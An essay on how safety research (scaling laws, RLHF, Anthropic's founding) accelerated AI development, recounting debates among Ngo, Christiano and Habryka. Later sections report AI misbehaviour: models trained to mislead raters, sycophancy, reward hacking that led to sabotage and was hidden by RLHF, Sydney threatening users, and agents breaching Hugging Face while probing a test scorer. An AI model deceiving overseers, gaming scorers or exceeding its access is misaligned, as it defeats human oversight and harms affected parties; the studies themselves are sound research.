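The evidence on how rivals reacted is mixed. Ngo credits the scaling paper with waking up academic researchers, but Gwern writes that the GPT-3 paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". Some of the little discussion it did get, he says, was sneering. Public interest picked up only when OpenAI let some people try the model themselves. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. He was wrong about the race, but his essay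 shows how little the published evidence had influenced people by then.

The influence of OpenAI's paper is clearer in the design of later models. DeepMind's Gopher was in line with the paper's mistaken advice to favour model size over training text. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached Gopher's loss with roughly a quarter of the compute. For two years, the paper's most distinctive recommendation led its readers to waste money. But publication also allowed DeepMind to find the error, and its correction made training cheaper for everyone.

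### How DeepMind came to build Gopher

DeepMind is the best test of whether the scaling laws drew other companies into the race, because it had the money and the researchers to build large language models and for some time chose not to. Ngo, who joined its safety team in 2018, recalls that the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI expected it to need a body, or at least a simulated one. One team was developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, where it hoped agents that hunted and ate each other would become intelligent much as animals had. The only language work Ngo remembers from 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like environments. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2.

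In 2019 Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the case for scale in a presentation to his team. He argued, from intuitions similar to Amodei's, that human-level AI might be about six years away. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI then tipped the balance. Irving knew that OpenAI had already built, but not released, models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he could tell them to do better. He also reproduced "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI, to counter the view of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that a system which learns only from text lacks any connection to the world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text had such a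 connection, and that their writing contains much of what they learned from it. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, whose final training run used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3's.

In Mallaby's account, the scaling laws played a small part in this. Hassabis's objection concerned what a model can learn from text at all, which a curve relating loss to compute could not resolve. Leike had already tried an argument from scale without success. Irving brought news in person, or at least strong hints, that a competitor was ahead. This account relies heavily on the memories of a few participants, and the retelling may have exaggerated Irving's role. But Ngo, who worked at DeepMind during much of this period, also credits Irving with consolidating its push into language models.

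Safety researchers seem to bear more responsibility here than the scaling laws do. Even if the January 2020 paper changed very little at DeepMind, a safety researcher from OpenAI may still have brought the race there.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Most of the other things that made the boom possible did not come from safety teams. Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. It suited large training runs because it can process all the words of a passage at once, which lets many processors share the work. But it had been available for three years when OpenAI released GPT-3, which Gwern calls a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018". The Transformer therefore explains how OpenAI could scale up so far, but not the timing.

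Cheaper processors don't fully explain the timing either. If the price of compute halves every two years, as in the usual statement of Moore's law, a laboratory with a fixed budget needs about 12 years to get 70 times as much. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in little more than a year, so most of the increase came from a decision to spend more.

The amount was within reach of other companies, however. DeepMind had already used an estimated 1,860 petaflop-days in 2017 to train its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, about half as much as GPT-3 took. So at least one other laboratory could have trained something close to GPT-3 before anyone had published the OpenAI formulas. Gwern also lists several large language models that companies built before GPT-3, including Google's T5 and Meena, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's Turing-NLG. Baidu's scaling study had been public since 2017, but apparently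 no company had responded by spending millions of dollars on a single language model.

Hao and Ngo disagree about whether this history was inevitable. OpenAI's leaders often defended their work on the assumption that human-level AI was coming regardless. Amodei told Hao that the company looked for less advanced systems that posed some of the same difficulties, to prepare for "the bigger leagues." Hao answers in *Empire of AI* that what OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable. She thinks the enormous costs of its models, and the race to scale them, could only have come from OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo replies that Hao does not take Moore's law seriously enough, and that somebody would have built large language models because computing kept getting cheaper.

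Ngo and Hao are partly arguing about different things. Ngo argues that large language models would have appeared somewhere, and he is almost certainly right. Any big technology company could already afford the $5 million to train GPT-3, and assuming Moore's law, the same run would cost about $600,000 by 2026. Hao's claim, at least in the passage Ngo quotes, is about the race and the harm it caused. Falling prices do not show that the race would have happened anyway. Google might have built a model like GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022 and used it quietly to improve its search results, with no public chatbot and no rush by competitors to catch up.

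Hao's view has some support from DeepMind, which was rich and ambitious yet kept working on virtual worlds after seeing GPT-1 and GPT-2. But Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were all training bigger language models by early 2020, so a very long delay is hard to believe. A reasonable guess is that Amodei's team brought models like GPT-3 forward by a year or two. That estimate covers all the team's work at OpenAI, and the published formulas can account for only a small part of the speedup.

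Losing even a year or two would matter if slower progress later did not make up for it. Some people in the field used to argue that delays are largely pointless, because chips keep getting cheaper and progress is then faster once it starts. One commenter on Ngo's post once found this argument extremely convincing but has since moved away from it. The commenter now thinks that if the enthusiasm for language models had come four years later, four more years of Moore's law would not have made the progress that followed much faster. If so, slower progress later would not make up for most of the time lost to OpenAI's early start.

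### How much of the spending the laws explain

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The total has probably risen since. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

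There is direct evidence that scaling laws affected some spending decisions. Altman's interview is one example. Another is a 2024 podcast with Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, which Willison (2024) quotes from a Bloomberg News report. Amodei called the laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe and said, "I am going to bet in favor of them continuing." Both men ran companies that depend on outside investors, so they had an interest in making growth sound predictable, but their companies did make the bets they described.

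The scaling laws gave OpenAI something to show investors when it had little else. Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, writes that OpenAI had no business model before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Its leaders told partners and investors that artificial general intelligence would eventually bring profits. A chart on which each larger model improves on the last by about the predicted amount makes that extraordinary promise easier to believe, but it could not show that the next model would earn back its cost.

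Spending also changed far more than the formulas did. In 2020, just after the laws were published, Gwern estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and he had to argue at length that such sums were reasonable. Even $100 million is only about one seven-thousandth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the first figure is for a single training run and the second is for everything the companies build. Investors could read the same formulas in 2020 as in 2023, but in November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and its immediate popularity showed that people wanted such a product and frightened OpenAI's competitors.

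Much of the money also goes to things that the 2020 laws do not describe. The four companies' totals include data centres that run finished models for customers and others that have nothing to do with language models. Caputo observes that by early 2025, pretraining's exponential demands were on course to run into resource shortages within a few years. Companies were still investing heavily, and reasoning systems offered another route to better models. Someone who pays for a data centre on that basis is betting on continued progress in AI generally, and a formula for pretraining loss supports only part of that bet.

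The scaling laws best explain the spending of 2020 and 2021, when a few laboratories paid for training runs that cost millions of dollars, with little revenue to justify them. Later products depended on the models those runs produced, so the laws also contributed to the spending that followed. But spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year requires customers, or at least a fear of losing them to a competitor, and ChatGPT explains both much better than the scaling laws do.

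## Training on human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew partly out of safety research. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, which Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others had developed in 2017 as a step towards overseeing more capable systems. Christiano defends that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's launch. In the comments, he argued about the research with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Their exchange is one of the few attempts to quantify how much a piece of safety research sped up AI.

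### How the method works

RLHF starts with people choosing between answers because comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Two raters who disagree about whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten will often agree on which of two answers is better.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so they cannot judge every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

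$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and his OpenAI colleagues had published in 2017. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, so the model can train on far more answers than people could rate.

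A model that pursues the score without limit eventually finds text that the reward model rates highly and people dislike. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{score} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π₀ the probability that the starting model gives the answer, π the probability under the model in training, and β the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 100 times as likely as at the start loses 4.6β points. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely, one scores a point higher and β is 0.5, the higher-scoring answer ends up 7.4 times as likely as the other. On this account, RLHF mostly changes how likely a model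 is to give each of the answers it could already produce.

### Why safety researchers started here

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest workable plan for alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions by how much they would like the consequences, and to train the system to take actions they rate highly. Other researchers hoped to write human values down as a formula, which seemed much harder to him.

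Christiano expected the simple version of RLHF to run into trouble. People cannot reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a system might behave well in training and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to address these problems by extending the method. In his own proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. In Geoffrey Irving's proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Both proposals need a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might later go wrong with it. He worked on RLHF to show that this basic step was possible and to get people working on its flaws.

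Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (research on how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check), defends this order of work in the comments on *What just happened?*. He argues that if a researcher got good results from debate without having tried RLHF, nobody could tell whether debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone had produced the results. Richard Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he would rather researchers studied debate out of curiosity.

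Marks has the better argument about experimental method, since a result without a baseline is hard to interpret. But this point does not resolve Ngo's complaint that very little in the papers that followed differs from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done. The same piece of engineering was both a baseline for debate and the core of a commercial product.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

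Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the clip that looked closer to the goal. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to make, without anyone writing a formula for one. Christiano had considered testing the method on computer-generated feedback first, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

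Christiano and Irving both thought language was the more important test. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype on an older kind of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then hoped to have a working language version by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He now says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving's team finished its first language project in 2019, using GPT-2. To do this, the team had to build much of the software for handling large language models, and that software contributed to capabilities regardless of how RLHF turned out.

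*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also describes an accident during the experiments. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty while the team was asleep. Raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so by morning the model was fluently writing such text in reply to almost anything.

In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. As the researchers optimised harder against the reward model, people's actual preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until higher reward-model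 scores went with worse summaries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and is pessimistic about most alignment work, praised this measurement. He said he was glad the researchers had realised that the method fails under too much pressure and had measured how much it could take. When a commenter pointed out this praise to Ngo, he called it surprising evidence and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

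By then Christiano considered the method nearly ready for production. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products, and the result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
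2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on about 31,000 further prompts, using PPO and the drift penalty. OpenAI mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because otherwise the model lost skill on standard tests.

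Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for this model took 60 petaflop-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers concluded that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective way to help customers than training bigger ones.

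The hundredfold difference in size makes the result look stronger than it is. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that the raters were judging a model OpenAI had trained to please raters. He first thought this made little difference to his argument, but later conceded that correcting for it could greatly reduce the factor. OpenAI did check with contractors who had supplied none of the training data, and they liked InstructGPT about as much. But OpenAI had recruited them through the same firms, and they judged the same kinds of prompts. The smaller model was also better than GPT-3 at answering the question it was given, but it did not know more.

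### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's other predecessor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet through a text-only browser. Schulman was working on it by 2021. He specialised in reinforcement learning but had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers him explaining that WebGPT was alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. This reasoning attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

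The argument was weak because it confused honesty with accuracy. A commenter on Ngo's post, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time, says he told everyone involved that this was obviously not a good way to help. One feature of WebGPT did help with oversight. The model had to collect quotations to support its answers, so raters could check the answers without doing the research themselves.

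According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback. Its browser had justified it as honesty research, but the team left the browser out of ChatGPT because it was unreliable.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. To build it, OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, had contractors write both sides of sample conversations, and then applied RLHF much as it had for InstructGPT. In February 2023 Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any earlier consumer application. Ngo does not clearly remember whether the team defended the launch on safety grounds, but he expects they thought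 someone else would do it if they did not.

### Whether supervised training would have done as well

In his post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important to companies' income at that point, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release, since he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had been warning for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

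Habryka overstated the similarity between the two models. As Christiano replied, capability improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and these gains did not come from the last round of training. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

They looked for evidence in two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning. It trained text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT, with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences. Another participant had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and found it unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on its first day and found it much better at dialogue.

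This comparison cannot settle the matter. The two models may also have differed in their pretraining data. More importantly, text-davinci-002 also learned from human feedback, since its training data included model answers that human reviewers had rated highly. At most, the comparison shows how much PPO adds to a simpler way of using people's ratings. It is weak evidence about what a company would have sold if nobody had worked on learning from human preferences.

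The InstructGPT paper has a cleaner test, because it compares models of the same size and origin. Raters preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to those with only supervised fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than over plain GPT-3. This supports a moderate version of Habryka's view, in which reinforcement learning helped noticeably but supervised training would have delivered a good part of the improvement. Ngo cites the paper against Christiano and adds that the 175-billion-parameter model that lost to the small InstructGPT had received supervised fine-tuning. That seems to be a mistake, since the paper's main comparison is with GPT-3 without fine-tuning.

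Microsoft's Bing chatbot became a second test case in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and it insulted and threatened users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. On that assumption, Habryka argued that supervised training yields an "economically unviable" product. A reply blamed poor training data instead, noting that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA also lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Bing also read web pages, so users could plant hostile text for it to find. Ngo's 2026 post states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but in the 2023 discussion this was only Gwern's guess.

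One participant, who called his view "pretty uninformed", suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does more to prevent bad ones. This fits the evidence better than either of the main positions. It would explain why comparisons of typical answers show modest gains while a chatbot's bad answers can embarrass a large company within days. It would also make RLHF more important commercially than its effect on average quality suggests, because executives decide whether to launch a product largely by what could go wrong.

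### Whether the interface or the model made the product

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly for other reasons: it conversed directly with ordinary users, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The launch of text-davinci-003 supports his view. Some users found that model roughly as good as ChatGPT, but it caused no sensation because people had to use it through a service meant for developers.

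ChatGPT needed both an easy interface and a model good enough to be worth using, and RLHF contributed to the model. Because both were necessary, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the success. A free chat page alone had not been enough for Meta, which put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for users in the United States in August 2022. The press mocked it for about a week, and no rush of users followed.

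Christiano objected that Habryka credited single events with so much influence on AI investment that their effects would add up to far more than all of it. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If a company needs both of its founders, each is responsible for all of it in the sense that it would not exist without that founder. The commenter is right, so even if RLHF had a large effect, the people who trained GPT-3.5 or decided to launch ChatGPT would be no less responsible.

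### From dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable. But Habryka was using a very broad definition of AI investment, under which the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size.

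They still disagreed about how much sooner very advanced AI would arrive. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2–5% would bring it forward by one or two weeks, and that an increase in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, including its effects on things other than money, was one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

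A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the extra money lasts for one year, or 52 weeks.

| Assumption | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Progress rises with the square root of investment | 0.5–1.3 weeks |
| Progress rises in proportion to investment | 1–2.6 weeks |
| In proportion, and each extra dollar counts three to five times | 3–13 weeks |

Christiano's figure of less than a week for a single year implies diminishing returns, as in the first row. The multiplier in the last row comes from Habryka, who thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly towards human-level AI than most AI spending, which includes areas like self-driving cars. Applying it to Christiano's range of one to four weeks gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's entire estimate. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.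 Most of the gap between the two men's estimates comes from the multiplier, which Habryka said he was very uncertain about and which neither could support with data.

ChatGPT's share also depends on the size of the total. One commenter thought the big technology companies could not usefully spend more than about $50 billion on AI in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would bring the total to $150 billion and ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%, or about three and a half weeks in proportion.

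The effect of ChatGPT's release can also be estimated from when the boom would otherwise have started. Christiano expected that the public would have noticed the progress in language models by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If a boom makes progress *s* times as fast and ChatGPT started it *w* weeks early, every later milestone arrives *w*(1 − 1/*s*) weeks sooner. For *w* = 15, that is 7.5 weeks if the boom doubles the speed of progress and 2.5 weeks if it raises it by a fifth. If the boom would otherwise have started a year later, the figures are 26 weeks and about 9.

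This version is more useful than the dollar figure because it does not depend on the size of the boom's first year. The release is responsible only for starting the boom early, not for all the later spending, which far exceeded $10 billion. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is plausible if GPT-4 would have had the same effect in March 2023. Habryka's estimate requires either a longer delay or a boom that more than doubled the speed of progress.

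These figures all describe the effect of ChatGPT's release, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share four to eight weeks. Christiano gave a much lower estimate in a footnote added long after he wrote the post: his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period, or a few days in all. He called this a wild guess, and it leaves out everyone else who worked on the method.

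### Who else would have built it

Christiano's defence relies heavily on replaceability. He was sure that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and he named Schulman as a likely candidate. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have tried RLHF or something just as good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had warned him forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka asked instead for examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano.

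DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot announced in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, is not a clear example of this. Irving led the work after leaving OpenAI, and DeepMind's experience with RLHF went back to the 2017 paper, which Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote while working there. In 2019 Leike, Martic and Ngo were using the method on DeepMind's safety team to teach characters in a virtual world to follow instructions. To make Sparrow, DeepMind fine-tuned its Chinchilla model with human feedback and a list of 23 rules. People who tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

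Hassabis later said, in a remark that Ngo quotes, that he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", and that a real chatbot turned out to need RLHF. DeepMind was probably the world's strongest laboratory in reinforcement learning. If its head was sceptical until his safety researchers proved him wrong, it is hard to be sure that others were about to do the same work.

Anthropic also had an assistant in 2022 and chose not to release it before ChatGPT. Several of its founders came from the team that developed RLHF, and its first paper presented the assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo takes the paper to mean that the researchers were inventing a language assistant so that they would have something to align. All three RLHF chatbots therefore came from one small circle of people worried about AI. Their existence shows that another laboratory could have taken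 OpenAI's place in 2022, but not what would have happened if the whole circle had held back.

Other work had much less to do with that circle. Academic researchers had been training simple agents from human ratings since at least 2008. In 2021 a team at Google and a large open collaboration called BigScience each published language models that learned to follow instructions by supervised training alone. Google also demonstrated its LaMDA language model publicly in May 2021. It launched Bard on a version of LaMDA in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT, so it had owned something close to a saleable chatbot for almost two years.

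LaMDA is the strongest evidence for Christiano's view, because Google could have opened a chatbot to the public without any help from safety researchers. But Google did so only after OpenAI forced it to. A fair guess is that without RLHF some company would still have had a popular chatbot by the end of 2023, though probably a ruder and less reliable one. That would put the contribution of all safety-motivated work on RLHF between a few weeks and several months, well above the few days Christiano estimated for his work alone.

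Christiano thinks critics are wrong to focus on RLHF. He told Habryka that the main argument for a negative impact is instead that safety-minded people helped to train large language models. This is persuasive, given how much Amodei contributed to GPT-3, but it does little to defend the safety team as a whole.

### What RLHF has done for safety

Researchers hoped that working on RLHF would give them an early start on methods for supervising stronger systems. Christiano concedes this went worse than he expected. He had thought debate and similar methods would begin to work in interesting ways on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. Most of the follow-up research had to wait for later models, so researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and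 spent the time on ideas that work at small scale.

Ngo is harsher and writes that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on overseeing strong models, and says neither went very far. In his account, Anthropic handed more and more of the human rater's job to AI systems, beginning with its 2022 *Constitutional AI* paper, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Marks accepts that safety work made AI more commercially valuable, but he thinks Ngo ignores what it achieved. He argues that today's models could do a great deal of damage, and that the main reason they mostly don't is that they refrain from it.

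The objection to blaming RLHF also applies to crediting it. If supervised training would have produced nearly as good a product, it would also have produced much of the everyday good behaviour that Marks values. Christiano can claim without contradiction that RLHF made it easier to study how alignment fails. Later research has supported that claim, though many of its findings are discouraging.

One of his early worries was that people would reward answers that only look good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people with limited time to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but better at convincing people that its answers were correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

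In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

Critics had also warned that RLHF might hide problems by removing their symptoms. In 2023 Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study those. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) later gave experimental support to the critics' concern. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. After they applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in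 conversation but still misbehaved as an agent taking actions on a computer, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat, the study shows that RLHF can hide such a problem but not how often it does.

The most serious failures now occur in agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Laboratories train such agents largely on tasks that a program can score, so the episode is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, but it resembles the failure that Stiennon and colleagues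 measured on Reddit summaries in 2020.

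## Anthropic: a safety laboratory that builds frontier models

In late 2020 Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Four of the seven co-founders (Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown) had co-written the scaling-law paper, and the group had just led the training of GPT-3, so few people knew more about making language models larger.

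Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders shared two beliefs. They thought that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that compute alone would not give a model good values, so developers also needed alignment research. People who held only the second belief could have set up a small research institute, but Anthropic's founders also wanted large models. When the company went public in November 2026, investors valued it at around $2 trillion.

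### The case for working at the frontier

The fullest statement of the founders' reasoning is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay that the company published in March of that year. It gives four reasons why safety research needs frontier models:

1. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods, such as debate between two AI systems, work only with large models.
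3. Researchers need to know how safety methods behave as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

According to a footnote, renting another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require developing the model in-house.

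Paul Christiano's experience supports the point about debate, which needed far larger models than he had expected. The point about dangers that emerge near human level is harder to assess, because no system had reached that level in 2023. It was a reason for Anthropic to stay close to the frontier for years, in case the important experiments became possible later.

Anthropic acknowledged that this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety research must not hasten the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. Anthropic wrote that it would have liked AI progress to be slower, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It therefore generally did not publish its capabilities research, and it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards.

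Amodei also argued to Perrigo that a careful company that competes successfully can influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top", in which they copy its safety measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs policy, described this as a commercial bet: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

The argument from influence gives Anthropic reason to build models closer to the frontier than the argument from research does. A researcher who needs a capable model to experiment on can probably manage with one slightly behind the best. But a company that wants rivals to copy it has to win customers from them, and in this market that usually takes a model at least as good as theirs.

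In *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it never discusses anyone's incentives. He argues that the founders, investors and employees would all gain a great deal from going faster, so a claim that they will resist needs an extended defence. Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?*, objects that the company ignores its founders' part in the story. In his view, Amodei's racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem that Amodei now offers to solve by racing for Anthropic. This history is a reason to be wary when the same people again argue that safety requires a bigger model, though it doesn't show that founding Anthropic was a mistake, since GPT-3 already existed in 2021 and leaving OpenAI could not undo it.

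### The first three assistants

Anthropic's first paper was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. They started with a pretrained model that could only continue text, and put a long prompt of invented dialogues before every conversation. In these dialogues, an assistant gave helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the model continued in the same manner. The researchers then trained the model to behave this way without the prompt.

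They also compared three ways of teaching a model which answers are good: imitating good examples, sorting answers into good and bad, and ranking answers from better to worse. When quality was a matter of degree, ranking worked much better than imitation, and its advantage often grew with model size. Sorting did about as well as imitation. Large models lost little or nothing in other skills when the researchers turned them into assistants.

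Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the ranking result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors talked to a model about whatever they liked and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two. The team trained the model on these choices, then about once a week collected new choices between the improved model's answers and trained again. This training raised large models' scores on almost all the team's standard language tests but lowered small models' scores. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted, because a model trained hard to be harmless tended to dodge questions.

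In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human judgements about harm with the model's own. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them, and the team then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced the contractors' in RLHF, though people still judged helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained by ordinary RLHF and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections to requests.

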